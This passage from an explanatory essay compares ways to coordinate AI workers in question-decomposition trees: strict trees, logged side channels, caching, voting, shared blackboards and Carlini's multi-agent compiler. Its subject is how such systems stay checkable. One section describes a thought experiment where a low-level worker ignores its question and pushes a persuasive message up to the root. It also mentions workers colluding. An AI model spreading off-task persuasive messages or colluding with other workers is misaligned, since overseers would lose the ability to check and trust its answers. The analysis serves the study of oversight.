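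Even if every worker passes its check, the final answer may be wrong. Ought worried that a large tree's computation might go wrong even though each worker acts sensibly given what it sees, because nobody sees all of it. In the original misreading of the dates, for example, the fault lay in P1's question rather than in either answer. Checkers would have to judge whether each question was clear as well as whether each answer was right, and they might miss the same ambiguity that P1 did. A single mistake can carry through to the final answer, as often happened when GPT-3 worked out nested arithmetic expressions step by step in early experiments by the research group EleutherAI.

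### Logging the messages

An obvious reply is to allow side channels but log every message and treat it as an input to whatever its recipient did next. The checker then judges stages of work instead of whole workers. A message can affect only what happens after it arrives, so no stage can depend on itself, which removes the circle. In the example, the stages are A1's draft, A2's count and A1's final list. At the last stage, the checker can see that A1's only new information was a count A2 made from A1's own draft, and that this count was no reason to remove the question mark.

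Logging lets a checker examine each step separately again, but it adds reading. In the bus example, the tree's eight links carry 16 messages if each carries one question and one answer. Direct exchanges of a question and a reply would add 30 messages if all 15 pairs at the bottom had one, but only eight if they were limited to the four pairs that depend on each other. A strict tree limits where an influence on A1 can come from, but relaying those four exchanges through it could take 20 hops, so it may well produce the longer transcript.

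Long transcripts are hard to check. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a failed run may contain hundreds of steps, with only one early decision causing the failure. Tracing it by hand takes too much work, and language models used as judges can be unreliable on long runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, adds that a wrong decision at step 7 may not show until tests fail much later, and that even frontier models are poor at finding the faulty step. Unlogged messages between models make review harder still, because reviewers can't see part of the evidence.

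It helps to know which agents could talk to each other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, studied 851 records of language-model agents at work, which already had labels for 14 kinds of failure. The common kinds differed with the shape of the system:

- In layered systems, which pass work forward through stages, agents withheld information or ignored what they received.
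- In centralized systems, the agent at the hub failed to check the results properly.
- In systems with a shared pool of messages, later readers reinterpreted earlier messages, and the work drifted away from the specification.

A strict tree has features of both layered and centralized systems, so its designers should probably expect lost details and poor final checks. Both problems occurred in the bus example, where the date format never reached A2 and P1 accepted the wrong count.

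Liu and colleagues then had models diagnose the failures, and scored the diagnoses from 0 to 1, giving rare kinds of failure as much weight as common ones. A small model scored 0.173 from the records alone, and 0.350 when its instructions also included the shape of the system, the usual rate of each failure in such systems and a short description of typical faults. A stronger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399.

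Even the best of these scores is low, and a correct diagnosis identifies the kind of fault but not the step where it occurred. In the main set of records, only one software framework ran each shape, so some of the differences between shapes may come from the frameworks. The researchers report similar patterns, though, in a set where one framework ran every shape. Their results favor systems whose channels the checker knows in advance, which include strict trees but also trees with a few side channels that the designer has declared.

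### One parent, one duty

Ought's rule that a worker should return whatever most helps its parent gives the worker a single goal, which the checker can also use to judge the work. If A2 asks A1 for a different date order, A1 has a second goal to weigh. The change would help A2, but P1 may have told R that the dates are day first, or may plan to give the same list to A3, and A1 can't see either. Partly for this reason, Ought preferred data that nobody can alter. A worker who wants a different version makes a new one and returns it to its parent, so every effect on the rest of the tree passes through someone who knows why the work was needed.

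A strict tree also keeps effort checkable. Under one of Ought's schemes, a parent has a budget of calls to workers, gives each child a share and gets back whatever the child doesn't use. If A2 can question A1 directly, A1 may use its share on work that its parent, P1, never requested. The experts in Blau's agency had a similar problem when advising colleagues took time from their own cases.

Some workers have to deal with things that change, such as a conversation with the bus company. For these cases, Ought suggested a pointer that nobody can copy. If P1 passes it to A1, P1 loses access, so only one worker at a time can speak to the company and the others can't interfere.

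Supporters of side channels could answer with a slightly longer rule, modeled on Fayol's bridge, under which a worker helps its parent, answers other workers' questions about its work, and tells its parent about anything it changes as a result. P1 would then know about the new date order before using the list. This rule is clear enough when two workers have one small point to settle. It would be much less clear if A1 received conflicting requests from five siblings, because A1 would have to decide whose need mattered most without knowing why P1 wanted the answers.

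### Reusing answers

Caching stores each answer with its input and reuses the answer when the same input comes up again. This would partly address Vaniver's objection about repeated proofs, because if workers in different branches ask for a lemma in the same words, only the first request needs a worker. Ought also suggested training software to recognize when two differently worded questions are probably the same.

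Pointers let the system reuse more cached work. If a worker decides what to do without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that decision whatever the pointer leads to. For example, it can reuse the first step in counting a list of four cancellations when counting a list of 4,000.

Caching is safe only if the same input should always lead to the same answer. Side messages break this condition if the system doesn't count them as input. The system would store A1's month-first list as the answer to "List the cancellations", and might later give it to a parent who reads the day first. The system could count A2's request as input, but then it could reuse the answer only when another worker received both the same question and the same request. Workers who receive no side messages would be unaffected, so the loss of reuse depends on how much the workers talk.

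If a cached answer is wrong, every parent who asks the question gets the same wrong answer, and asking again doesn't help. A parent who wants a second opinion has to bypass the cache, or the system has to compare several fresh answers before storing one.

### When workers make the same mistake

Suppose P1 asks three workers whether a certain bus ran and accepts the majority's answer. Each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If two of the workers copy the third, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time. With seven workers, the majority is wrong 3.3 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent of the time if six copy the seventh.

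People's errors become less independent even when they see only each other's numbers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. After each round they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

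This is partly because, when errors are measured as squared distances from the truth, the error of a group's average equals the members' average error minus the variance of their guesses. Say the true number is 200 and two people guess 150 and 250. Each is off by 50, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 230, each guess is closer to the truth, but their average is now off by 30. A parent who sees two workers agree on 230 may also trust the answer more than before, when the gap between the guesses showed that at least one was wrong.

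The damage isn't inevitable. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both the distribution of first estimates and the shape of the network. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment also couldn't explain their reasoning to each other, so it measured the effect of seeing estimates rather than discussing them.

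Studies of groups that search for solutions disagree about how well connected the members should be. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents who worked on a complex problem and imitated more successful agents. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because the agents stopped exploring too soon. Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with people. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes their experiment, in which groups of 16 spent 15 rounds looking for the best spot on a hidden map and each person saw the choices and scores of three others. Groups with shorter paths between members earned more, perhaps because people copied only partly and kept exploring. But *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) points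 out that the chance of finding the best solution did not differ significantly between networks.

Which network works better may depend on what people do with the information. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that slower networks do better when members copy the best performer, and faster ones when they copy the most common solution. Similarly, Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found that groups with slower networks consistently did better in 16 data science competitions where participants adopted only solutions better than their own. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks do better when agents mostly copy, and dense ones when they mostly combine their different skills.

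All this supports keeping workers apart when they answer the same question, but it has much less bearing on A1 and A2, who have different questions. A1 can tell A2 how it wrote the dates without influencing what A2 thinks the count should be. *Facts and Figuring* (2014) suggests a similar distinction between facts and theories. In its experiment, groups solved a mystery modeled on the board game Clue, and the most clustered networks performed best overall even though their members proposed fewer different theories. A designer could forbid messages among workers who vote on one answer but allow them between workers whose tasks depend on each other.

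Isolation also doesn't guarantee independence if the workers are copies of one model. He and colleagues repeated the map experiment with 16 copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before receiving any information from each other, the copies chose the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised their average score by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice of network changed it by less than three points. Once they could see their neighbors' choices, they also copied more than people did, choosing a spot at or very near a neighbor's last choice in 77 percent of turns, or 86 percent with random starts, compared with 54 percent for people. The study tested only one model with one set of instructions, but it shows that three isolated copies may provide only one independent opinion.

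### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used isolated workers to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

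The MAKER system gave each move to separate copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the other copies' answers. It returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking fresh copies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the copies handling the next move. It completed all the moves without a mistake.

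If each vote is correct with probability *p*, the errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer gains a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

If workers are wrong 20 percent of the time, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to 1.5 percent. If they are wrong once in a thousand times, the same rule cuts the rate to about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is roughly 0.1 percent.

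These figures depend on errors being independent, which Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. They also found that very long or badly formatted answers often signaled confused reasoning, so the system discarded them. When they tried repairing the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain.

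MAKER shows that isolation and voting can make a very long computation reliable when everyone knows what each worker needs. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contained everything that mattered about the earlier moves. The moves formed a chain, not a branching tree, and no version of the experiment let the workers talk to each other. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general system that splits problems itself, voting on how to divide them and how to combine the results. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that task still has clearly separate parts.

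They also expect such systems to be easier to control. A worker with one small task needs to see and affect very little, so people can audit it more easily, and several workers who handle the same step independently have less opportunity to collude.

### A message that rises because it is persuasive

Critics of HCH have described how a tree could go wrong without any side channels. A worker far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and argues for it. If the argument is compelling, the worker's parent passes it on, and so does the parent above. This can happen even if everyone, including the worker, is honest.

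The problem gets worse as the tree grows. Suppose the bottom level has a million workers and one in 10,000 sends such a message, so that a hundred messages start moving up. Where two of them meet, the parent passes on whichever seems more important. The messages that reach the root have been selected many times for seeming important, not for being true. It helps little if the errors are independent, because the parents are choosing between messages rather than taking a vote.

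This is a thought experiment, part of a wider dispute about whether a tree of copies would share the faults of human bureaucracies. Side channels would hardly help, since they would give a persuasive message more ways to spread. Local checks should stop some of these messages, because a checker who compares the answer with the question will notice that the answer is about something else. But Ought's rule doesn't forbid them, since a worker who sincerely thinks its parent needs a warning is following the rule by sending one. A narrower rule, to answer the question and add nothing, would block most of these messages, but it would also stop A1 from mentioning that several pages of the bus company's log are missing.

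## The case for a shared workspace instead of messages

A1 could mention the missing pages more easily if it could leave a note where any worker might look. In a shared workspace, workers write to a common store and read from it instead of sending each other messages. Computer scientists call such a store a blackboard, after the image of experts who stand around a board and add to it whenever they can help. *ARIADNE* (2026), which applies the idea to competitive programming, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because a blackboard gradually collects guesses, constraints and partial results that all agents can build on.

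### How Hearsay-II understood a sentence

The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s with money from DARPA, the US defense research agency. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts and had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that speech is ambiguous at every stage. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four candidates for a three-word phrase. Hearsay-II therefore kept many competing guesses, which its designers called hypotheses. Each had a position in the recording and a credibility rating from 0 to 100.

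The blackboard had several levels, including short segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Thirteen programs, called knowledge sources, read guesses at one level and usually wrote new ones at another. Each knowledge source had a condition and an action, and none called another directly. When a change on the blackboard met the condition, the action joined a queue. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one.

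Erman and colleagues follow the program through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. At first the board held 90 guesses at single words. Only four were right, and neither "any" nor "Feigenbaum" was among them. One knowledge source had joined "and" to "Feldman" to form the end of a sentence, with a rating of 90. The next steps were:

1. The new phrase triggered a knowledge source that knew the grammar. It listed 100 words that could come before "and Feldman".
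2. The list triggered another that compared each word with the recording. It rejected 76 of them, and "Feigenbaum" got the highest rating of the rest, 80.
3. This triggered a third, which wrote "Feigenbaum and Feldman" on the board with a rating of 85.
4. The longer phrase triggered the grammar program again. It found eight words that could come next on the left, including "by", which was already on the board.

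Meanwhile, the system had built "are any" at the start of the sentence. When it later added "any" to the front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", the two phrases shared a word, so the system merged them into the whole question.

### Writing for an unknown reader

In HWIM, a competing speech system, the programs called each other, and the caller passed on the data it had selected as relevant. P1 did much the same when it gave A2 a list of dates without the format. Erman and colleagues note that on a blackboard, a program can use a result even if the program that wrote it could not identify who would need it and the reader could not identify who could supply it. Nobody therefore has to foresee that A2 will need A1's date format, but A1 still has to judge the format worth writing down, and A2 has to look for it.

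The designers chose a blackboard because they expected to keep changing the knowledge sources and how they interacted. This flexibility has drawbacks when the pattern of interaction is already known. HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, had no blackboard and combined most of its knowledge in advance into a single network of possible sentences. On the same task, HARPY misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and was faster. Erman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HARPY's more thorough search and better tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blackboard. They also expected HARPY's design to work poorly with more complex kinds of knowledge.

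### Contention, clutter and wrong entries

Two workers may try to change the same entry at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to handle this. The simplest is to keep the last change to arrive, which loses the other version. A store can also keep every version, accept a fact only when enough agents agree on it, or give each part an owner.

A busy board also takes a lot of reading. If each of *n* workers posts one entry and reads everyone else's, they read *n*(*n* − 1) entries in total. That is 30 for the six workers at the bottom of the bus example, but 999,000 for a thousand workers. Hearsay-II similarly needed its scheduler because every guess could trigger several more. When the designers ran every triggered action in one experiment instead of choosing the most promising, the error rate rose from 29 to 48 percent and processing took more than twice as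 long.

Wrong entries can do more damage than wrong messages because everyone may read them. In early versions of Hearsay-II, knowledge sources reacted to interesting guesses about sounds and syllables as soon as they appeared. This was counterproductive because the ratings at those levels were too unreliable to show which guesses to pursue. Even for words, the correct guess ranked on average only between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors. The designers changed the system so that it finished each of the lower levels before starting the next.

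### Blackboards for language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a system whose agents communicate only through a board. Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question, and others have fixed jobs, such as planning, criticizing, resolving conflicts and removing useless messages. In each of up to four rounds, a control unit reads the board and chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and adds to it.

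The system used two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and averaged 81.7 percent on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The best competing multi-agent system, in which agents debate, averaged 80.6 percent, and Qwen alone, reasoning step by step, averaged 80.1. The advantage is small and depends on the model. When every agent used Qwen, the board raised the score on a set of hard math problems from 76.4 to 78.6 percent, but when every agent used Llama, the score fell from 62.2 to 58.4.

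Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let agents decide when to write. Accuracy on three tests changed by about half a point at most, but the agents used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens. As in Hearsay-II, choosing which agent acts next saved a lot of work.

A blackboard might be more useful when no single agent has all the information. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, tested this on questions whose answers were in a large collection of data files. They divided the files among helper agents, which studied them in advance. A main agent then posted requests on a board, and each helper decided whether it could help. In a second system, the main agent assigned tasks to the same helpers by name. In a third, the main agent received the five files that a search program ranked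 as most similar to the question. The table shows the average percentage score on three sets of questions.

| Model | Five most similar files | Assigned tasks | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The blackboard did best with every model. One question required patients' ages from one file and a particular protein score from another. The blackboard system found both and correctly answered 60. The system with assigned tasks picked a different protein measure from the wrong file and answered 74. On the largest collection, 1,556 astronomy files, the blackboard raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 8.5 to 18.0 percent.

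These results challenge strict trees less than they seem to. Salemi and colleagues did not want the helpers to influence each other, so the helpers wrote their replies on a separate board that only the main agent could read. The system worked like a parent that sends the same question to all its children and lets those with nothing to add stay silent, which a strict tree could also do. It did better because the main agent did not have to know in advance which helper had the right file. It also cost about 1.8 times as much as assigning tasks, and nobody tested how well task assignment would have done with the same money.

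In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents and a set of isolated agents the same number of tokens. When every agent had all the information, none of the existing methods they tested beat a majority vote among isolated agents. When each agent had only some of the facts, groups that shared their facts did much better. With a 27-billion-parameter model, these groups succeeded about a third more often than the isolated agents would have if a perfect judge had picked a correct answer whenever one of them gave it.

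This fits the earlier distinction between workers who answer the same question and workers whose tasks depend on each other. What the workers share also matters. He, Cai and colleagues tested boards that accept only facts, and others where agents may post an analysis only after reading every fact. The second rule lets workers use each other's evidence before anyone's conclusion can sway them.

In another experiment, each agent could read only one message but could give that allowance to a colleague. The agents began to pool their allowances, so that some could read everything and act as hubs, though nobody had assigned them that role. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. When agents can read only a limited amount, a shared workspace may therefore develop intermediaries much like the parents in a question tree.

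### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a shared workspace for a much longer task. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator and no way to send each other messages. They shared only a repository, a store of files that keeps a history of every change.

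An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a folder called "current_tasks". If two agents claimed the same task, the repository's software accepted the first claim and made the second agent choose something else. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. Agents that got stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed.

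Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites and could build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated ran slowly.

The arrangement worked well while there were many separate problems. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But compiling the kernel, the core of Linux, was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Claims couldn't help, because there was only one task to claim. Messages might have stopped the agents from overwriting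 each other, but 15 of them would still have had nothing to do.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents could compile some of those files with GCC instead and test again. If their compiler miscompiled one of 1,024 files, halving the suspect files each time would find it in ten tests. Because each agent started with a different random selection, the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

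Some files worked separately but failed together. Halving can miss these faults because the failure disappears when the two files are in different halves. Carlini needed another technique to search for such pairs. Even a good division of the work left a few dependencies that nobody could see by looking at one file.

The project shows that agents can build something large with no channel except a common store. But the store did not divide the work for them. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* reports a commenter's objection that a human had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the bug that stopped all 16 agents. Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. He did not compare these agents with ones that could talk to each other, so the project can't show whether messages would have made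 the work faster.

The agents also didn't always find what was already in the store. They often wrote code that duplicated what another part of the compiler could do, and Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. A shared store would make Vaniver's repeated proofs less likely, but workers would still need a good way to search it.

### Files instead of retelling

A system can also use a store to support a tree. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates subagents to search for information in parallel. Subagents can save their results to files and pass the lead agent a reference, so that details don't get lost when the lead agent retells them. LangChain's *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering* recommends the same practice to "minimize the game of telephone".

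The lead agent also saves its own plan, because the system cuts off the conversation at 200,000 tokens. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system, Willison (2025) quotes its developers as saying that agents in early versions distracted each other with too many updates. A file avoids some of that distraction, because agents don't have to read it until they need it.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends shared state for work in which agents build on each other's findings, but an orchestrator with subagents for tasks that divide clearly. It advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

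### Can a checker still follow the work?

If workers can change or delete anything in a shared workspace, a checker may be unable to tell what a worker saw when it wrote its answer. A versioned, append-only store solves this problem if it also records which versions each worker opened. Workers can add entries but never alter or remove them, and a correction becomes a new version next to the old one. A checker can then judge a worker from its question, the entries it opened and its answer, much as in a strict tree. Entries can refer only to earlier ones, which rules out circular references, as logging does for messages.

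However, a strict tree limits what each worker can read, while a shared store needs a separate rule for this. If every worker opens the whole board, as in Han and Zhang's system, each check gets longer as the board grows. The designer could cap the number of entries a worker may open, or show each worker only part of the store. *PatchBoard* (2026) suggests that narrower views can improve the work too. Its shared store, which gives agents limited views and checks every change before accepting it, completed more tasks in a simulated environment than two ordinary blackboards did. Removing the limited views was among the changes that lowered its performance most.

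Keeping everything may also make the work slightly worse. When Han and Zhang had the cleaning agent mark redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three tests. A store could avoid most of this loss by hiding redundant messages from the workers while keeping them for the checker, though Han and Zhang did not test that.

In the bus example, suppose A1 posts its list without a note on the format, and A2 misreads it as before and posts a count of three. So far the store has not prevented the error. Then A3, while using the bus company's log to find the worst routes, notices that the first cancellation was on "Monday 10 February" and posts a second version of the list with the months in words.

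If the store kept only the latest version, a checker would find a list with one winter cancellation beside a count of three, and would probably conclude that A2 had miscounted. A versioned store links A2's count to the first version of the list, so the checker can see how the mistake arose. As in Ought's open workspaces, the system can also mark the count as out of date so that another worker redoes it. Hearsay-II used similar links, so a change to one guess affected every larger guess that contained it.

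This repair depends on A3 happening to notice the problem. A store that checks entries before accepting them could prevent the problem if the designer required every date to have the form 2025-02-10. The designer would have to think of dates in advance, as P1 would have had to, but could write the rule once for all workers instead of repeating it in each question. The check would cover only the form of the date, so if A1 misread the log and wrote 2025-10-02, the store would accept it.

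A shared store would help A3 and B1 more, because B1 could open the list of worst routes without waiting for P1, R and P2 to pass it on. B2 and B3 instead each need to know whether the other is counting the mechanics' wages. They could use claims like those in Carlini's project, so that whoever first claims "mechanics' wages" counts them. But this works only if both use the same name. If B2 claims "vehicle maintenance" and B3 claims "staff pay", the store will accept both claims, and the wages may still be counted twice.

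## Can whoever divides the work foresee who will need to talk?

P2 could have kept B2 and B3 from counting the mechanics' wages twice by telling one of them to leave the wages out, but only if it had noticed the overlap before anyone looked at the accounts. If parents can usually spot such overlaps in advance, they can deal with them in the questions they write, and workers wouldn't need side channels. But workers would need another way to handle any dependencies that appear only after work has begun.

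### Cutting where the links are weakest

Simon (1962) argues in *The Architecture of Complexity* that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take much longer. A room therefore behaves almost as if it were alone over an hour, but over a week its temperature depends on how warm the other rooms are overall, and hardly at all on any single cubicle. Psych Safety's summary of the paper uses the idea to justify treating teams in organizations as semi-autonomous.

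The bus question comes close to this, since only the link between A3 and B1 crosses between branches. P1 and P2 can therefore work mostly alone and each give R a summary. But that one link doesn't fit Simon's picture, because B1 needs the exact route numbers rather than a summary. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, similarly notes that complex systems in general have connections that cut across the hierarchy, which Simon hoped would matter less.

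A designer can also divide the work so that fewer links remain. In 1972, the software engineer David Parnas compared two ways to split a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In one, each module carried out a step of the processing, such as reading the lines or sorting them, so every module depended on how the program stored the lines. In the other, one module handled storage and the rest called it to get what they needed. To change the storage format, a programmer had to alter every module of the first version but only one of the second. Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and to hide each of them inside a single module.

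P1 could hide the date format in the same way. Instead of passing A1's list to A2, it could ask A1 how many cancellations fell in each month. The dates would never leave A1, so nobody else could misread them, and P1 wouldn't have to know that people write dates differently. But A1 would then have two tasks, and with thousands of cancellations it might not finish them in 15 minutes.

Some decisions affect too many parts to hide in one of them. Cataldo and Herbsleb explain in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013) that designers make these decisions first, as "design rules" that everyone has to follow. If P1 writes a date format into both questions, it sets a design rule. Cataldo and Herbsleb think this works well as long as the parts and the links between them stay the same. In software these often change, because customers change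 their requirements and a new feature may affect several modules at once. Cataldo and Herbsleb also cite research in which modular designs led teams to overestimate their independence, so they had far more problems when they put the parts together.

### Designs that a team cannot reach

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that an organization inevitably produces designs that copy its own communication structure. If two parts of a system have to work together, the people responsible for them must agree on how, so they need to be in contact. Chaco Canyon Consulting quotes his mathematical term for this, a homomorphism, in which each pair of interacting parts corresponds to a pair of groups. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. A computer industry magazine published it instead,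 and Fred Brooks later named the idea "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

Conway also concluded that whoever organizes a design team has already made some of the design decisions, knowingly or not. For any team, Conway wrote, there is "a class of design alternatives that cannot be effectively pursued", because the necessary lines of communication don't exist. Suppose the old buses at one depot cause most of the cancellations and most of the repair bills. P1's workers see the cancellations and P2's workers see the bills, so neither branch has much reason to suspect the depot. R could make the connection only if both branches happened to mention the depot in their reports. By dividing the question into reliability and cost, R has made the most useful answer hard to find, even if every worker does its task perfectly.

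The general claim, which later researchers call the mirroring hypothesis, is that the ties in an organization match the technical links in what it builds. In 2012, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested it on pairs of software products that did the same job, one from a company and the other from an open-source community, whose members have looser ties. In every pair, the open-source product was more modular, and in the most extreme case a change to one part could spread eight times as far in the company's product. This fits Conway's law, but the product's structure may also shape the organization, because scattered volunteers can hardly contribute to a program unless it is already divided into separable pieces.

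Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies in 2016 and found that mirroring was common in firms but not universal. Open-source projects were the main exception. Their contributors often worked on closely linked code without the organizational ties that the hypothesis predicts, and relied on tools that let them all see each other's changes. Such projects resemble a shared workspace more than either a strict tree or an office full of people talking.

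### Counting the conversations a task requires

Even where the two structures match, the match may not help the work. To test that, researchers need to know which conversations the work requires. In 2006, Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb described how to compute this from a software project's records. The method combines two matrices:

- The assignment matrix, *TA*, has a row for each worker and a column for each task. An entry is 1 if the worker has that task and 0 otherwise. In software, the tasks are usually files that a developer has changed.
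- The dependency matrix, *TD*, has a row and a column for each task, and shows how strongly any two tasks depend on each other. For files, Cataldo and Herbsleb count how often developers changed both as part of the same piece of work.

The matrix of coordination requirements is then

*CR* = *TA* × *TD* × *TA*ᵀ,

where *TA*ᵀ is *TA* with its rows and columns swapped. *CR* has a row and a column for each worker, and the entry for two workers adds up all the dependencies between one worker's tasks and the other's. If Ann changes file 1 and Ben changes files 2 and 3, and file 1 has changed together with file 2 four times and with file 3 once, their entry is 5. Two workers with an entry above zero form a coordination requirement, which means that each needs to know something about the other's work.

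Congruence is the share of coordination requirements that actual communication matches:

congruence = (pairs that need to coordinate and do) / (pairs that need to coordinate).

In the bus example, each of the six workers at the bottom has exactly one task, so *CR* is the same as *TD*:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
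| **A3** | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Each pair appears twice, so there are four coordination requirements. The side channels the designer allows determine how many of them the workers can meet directly.

| Side channels | Number | Requirements matched | Congruence | Channels nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
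| None (strict tree) | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Between siblings | 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Between all pairs | 15 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Only between the four dependent pairs | 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last arrangement is the most efficient, but a designer can choose it only if they know the four pairs in advance. A designer who knew that much might not need the channels at all. Opening channels between siblings takes much less knowledge and covers most of the requirements, though it misses A3 and B1.

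If one worker did both A1's and A2's tasks, the dependency between those tasks would move to the diagonal of *CR*, which pairs each worker with itself, and only three coordination requirements would remain. Galbraith's self-contained tasks reduce the need for coordination in the same way.

But congruence is a crude measure. It gives a strict tree zero even if P1 relays every message perfectly, and it ignores anything P1 settles in the questions it asks. *Coordination without discussion?* gives the reasoning behind the measure, which is that an organization's capability to coordinate must at least meet its coordination requirements. Direct messages are only one way to provide that capability.

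### What the experts on an aircraft engine missed

The best evidence on foresight comes from a Pratt & Whitney engine for large passenger aircraft. A separate team designed each of its 54 components. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) compared the links between those components with the conversations between their designers.

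Sosa and colleagues asked experienced designers which components depended on which others, for example because one passed heat or vibration to another. The designers identified 569 interfaces. The researchers then asked each team which other teams it had gone to for technical information. The table covers all 2,862 possible links, counting each direction separately.

| | Experts listed an interface | Experts listed no interface |
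|---|---|---|
| Team asked for information | 349 | 74 |
| Team did not ask | 220 | 2,219 |

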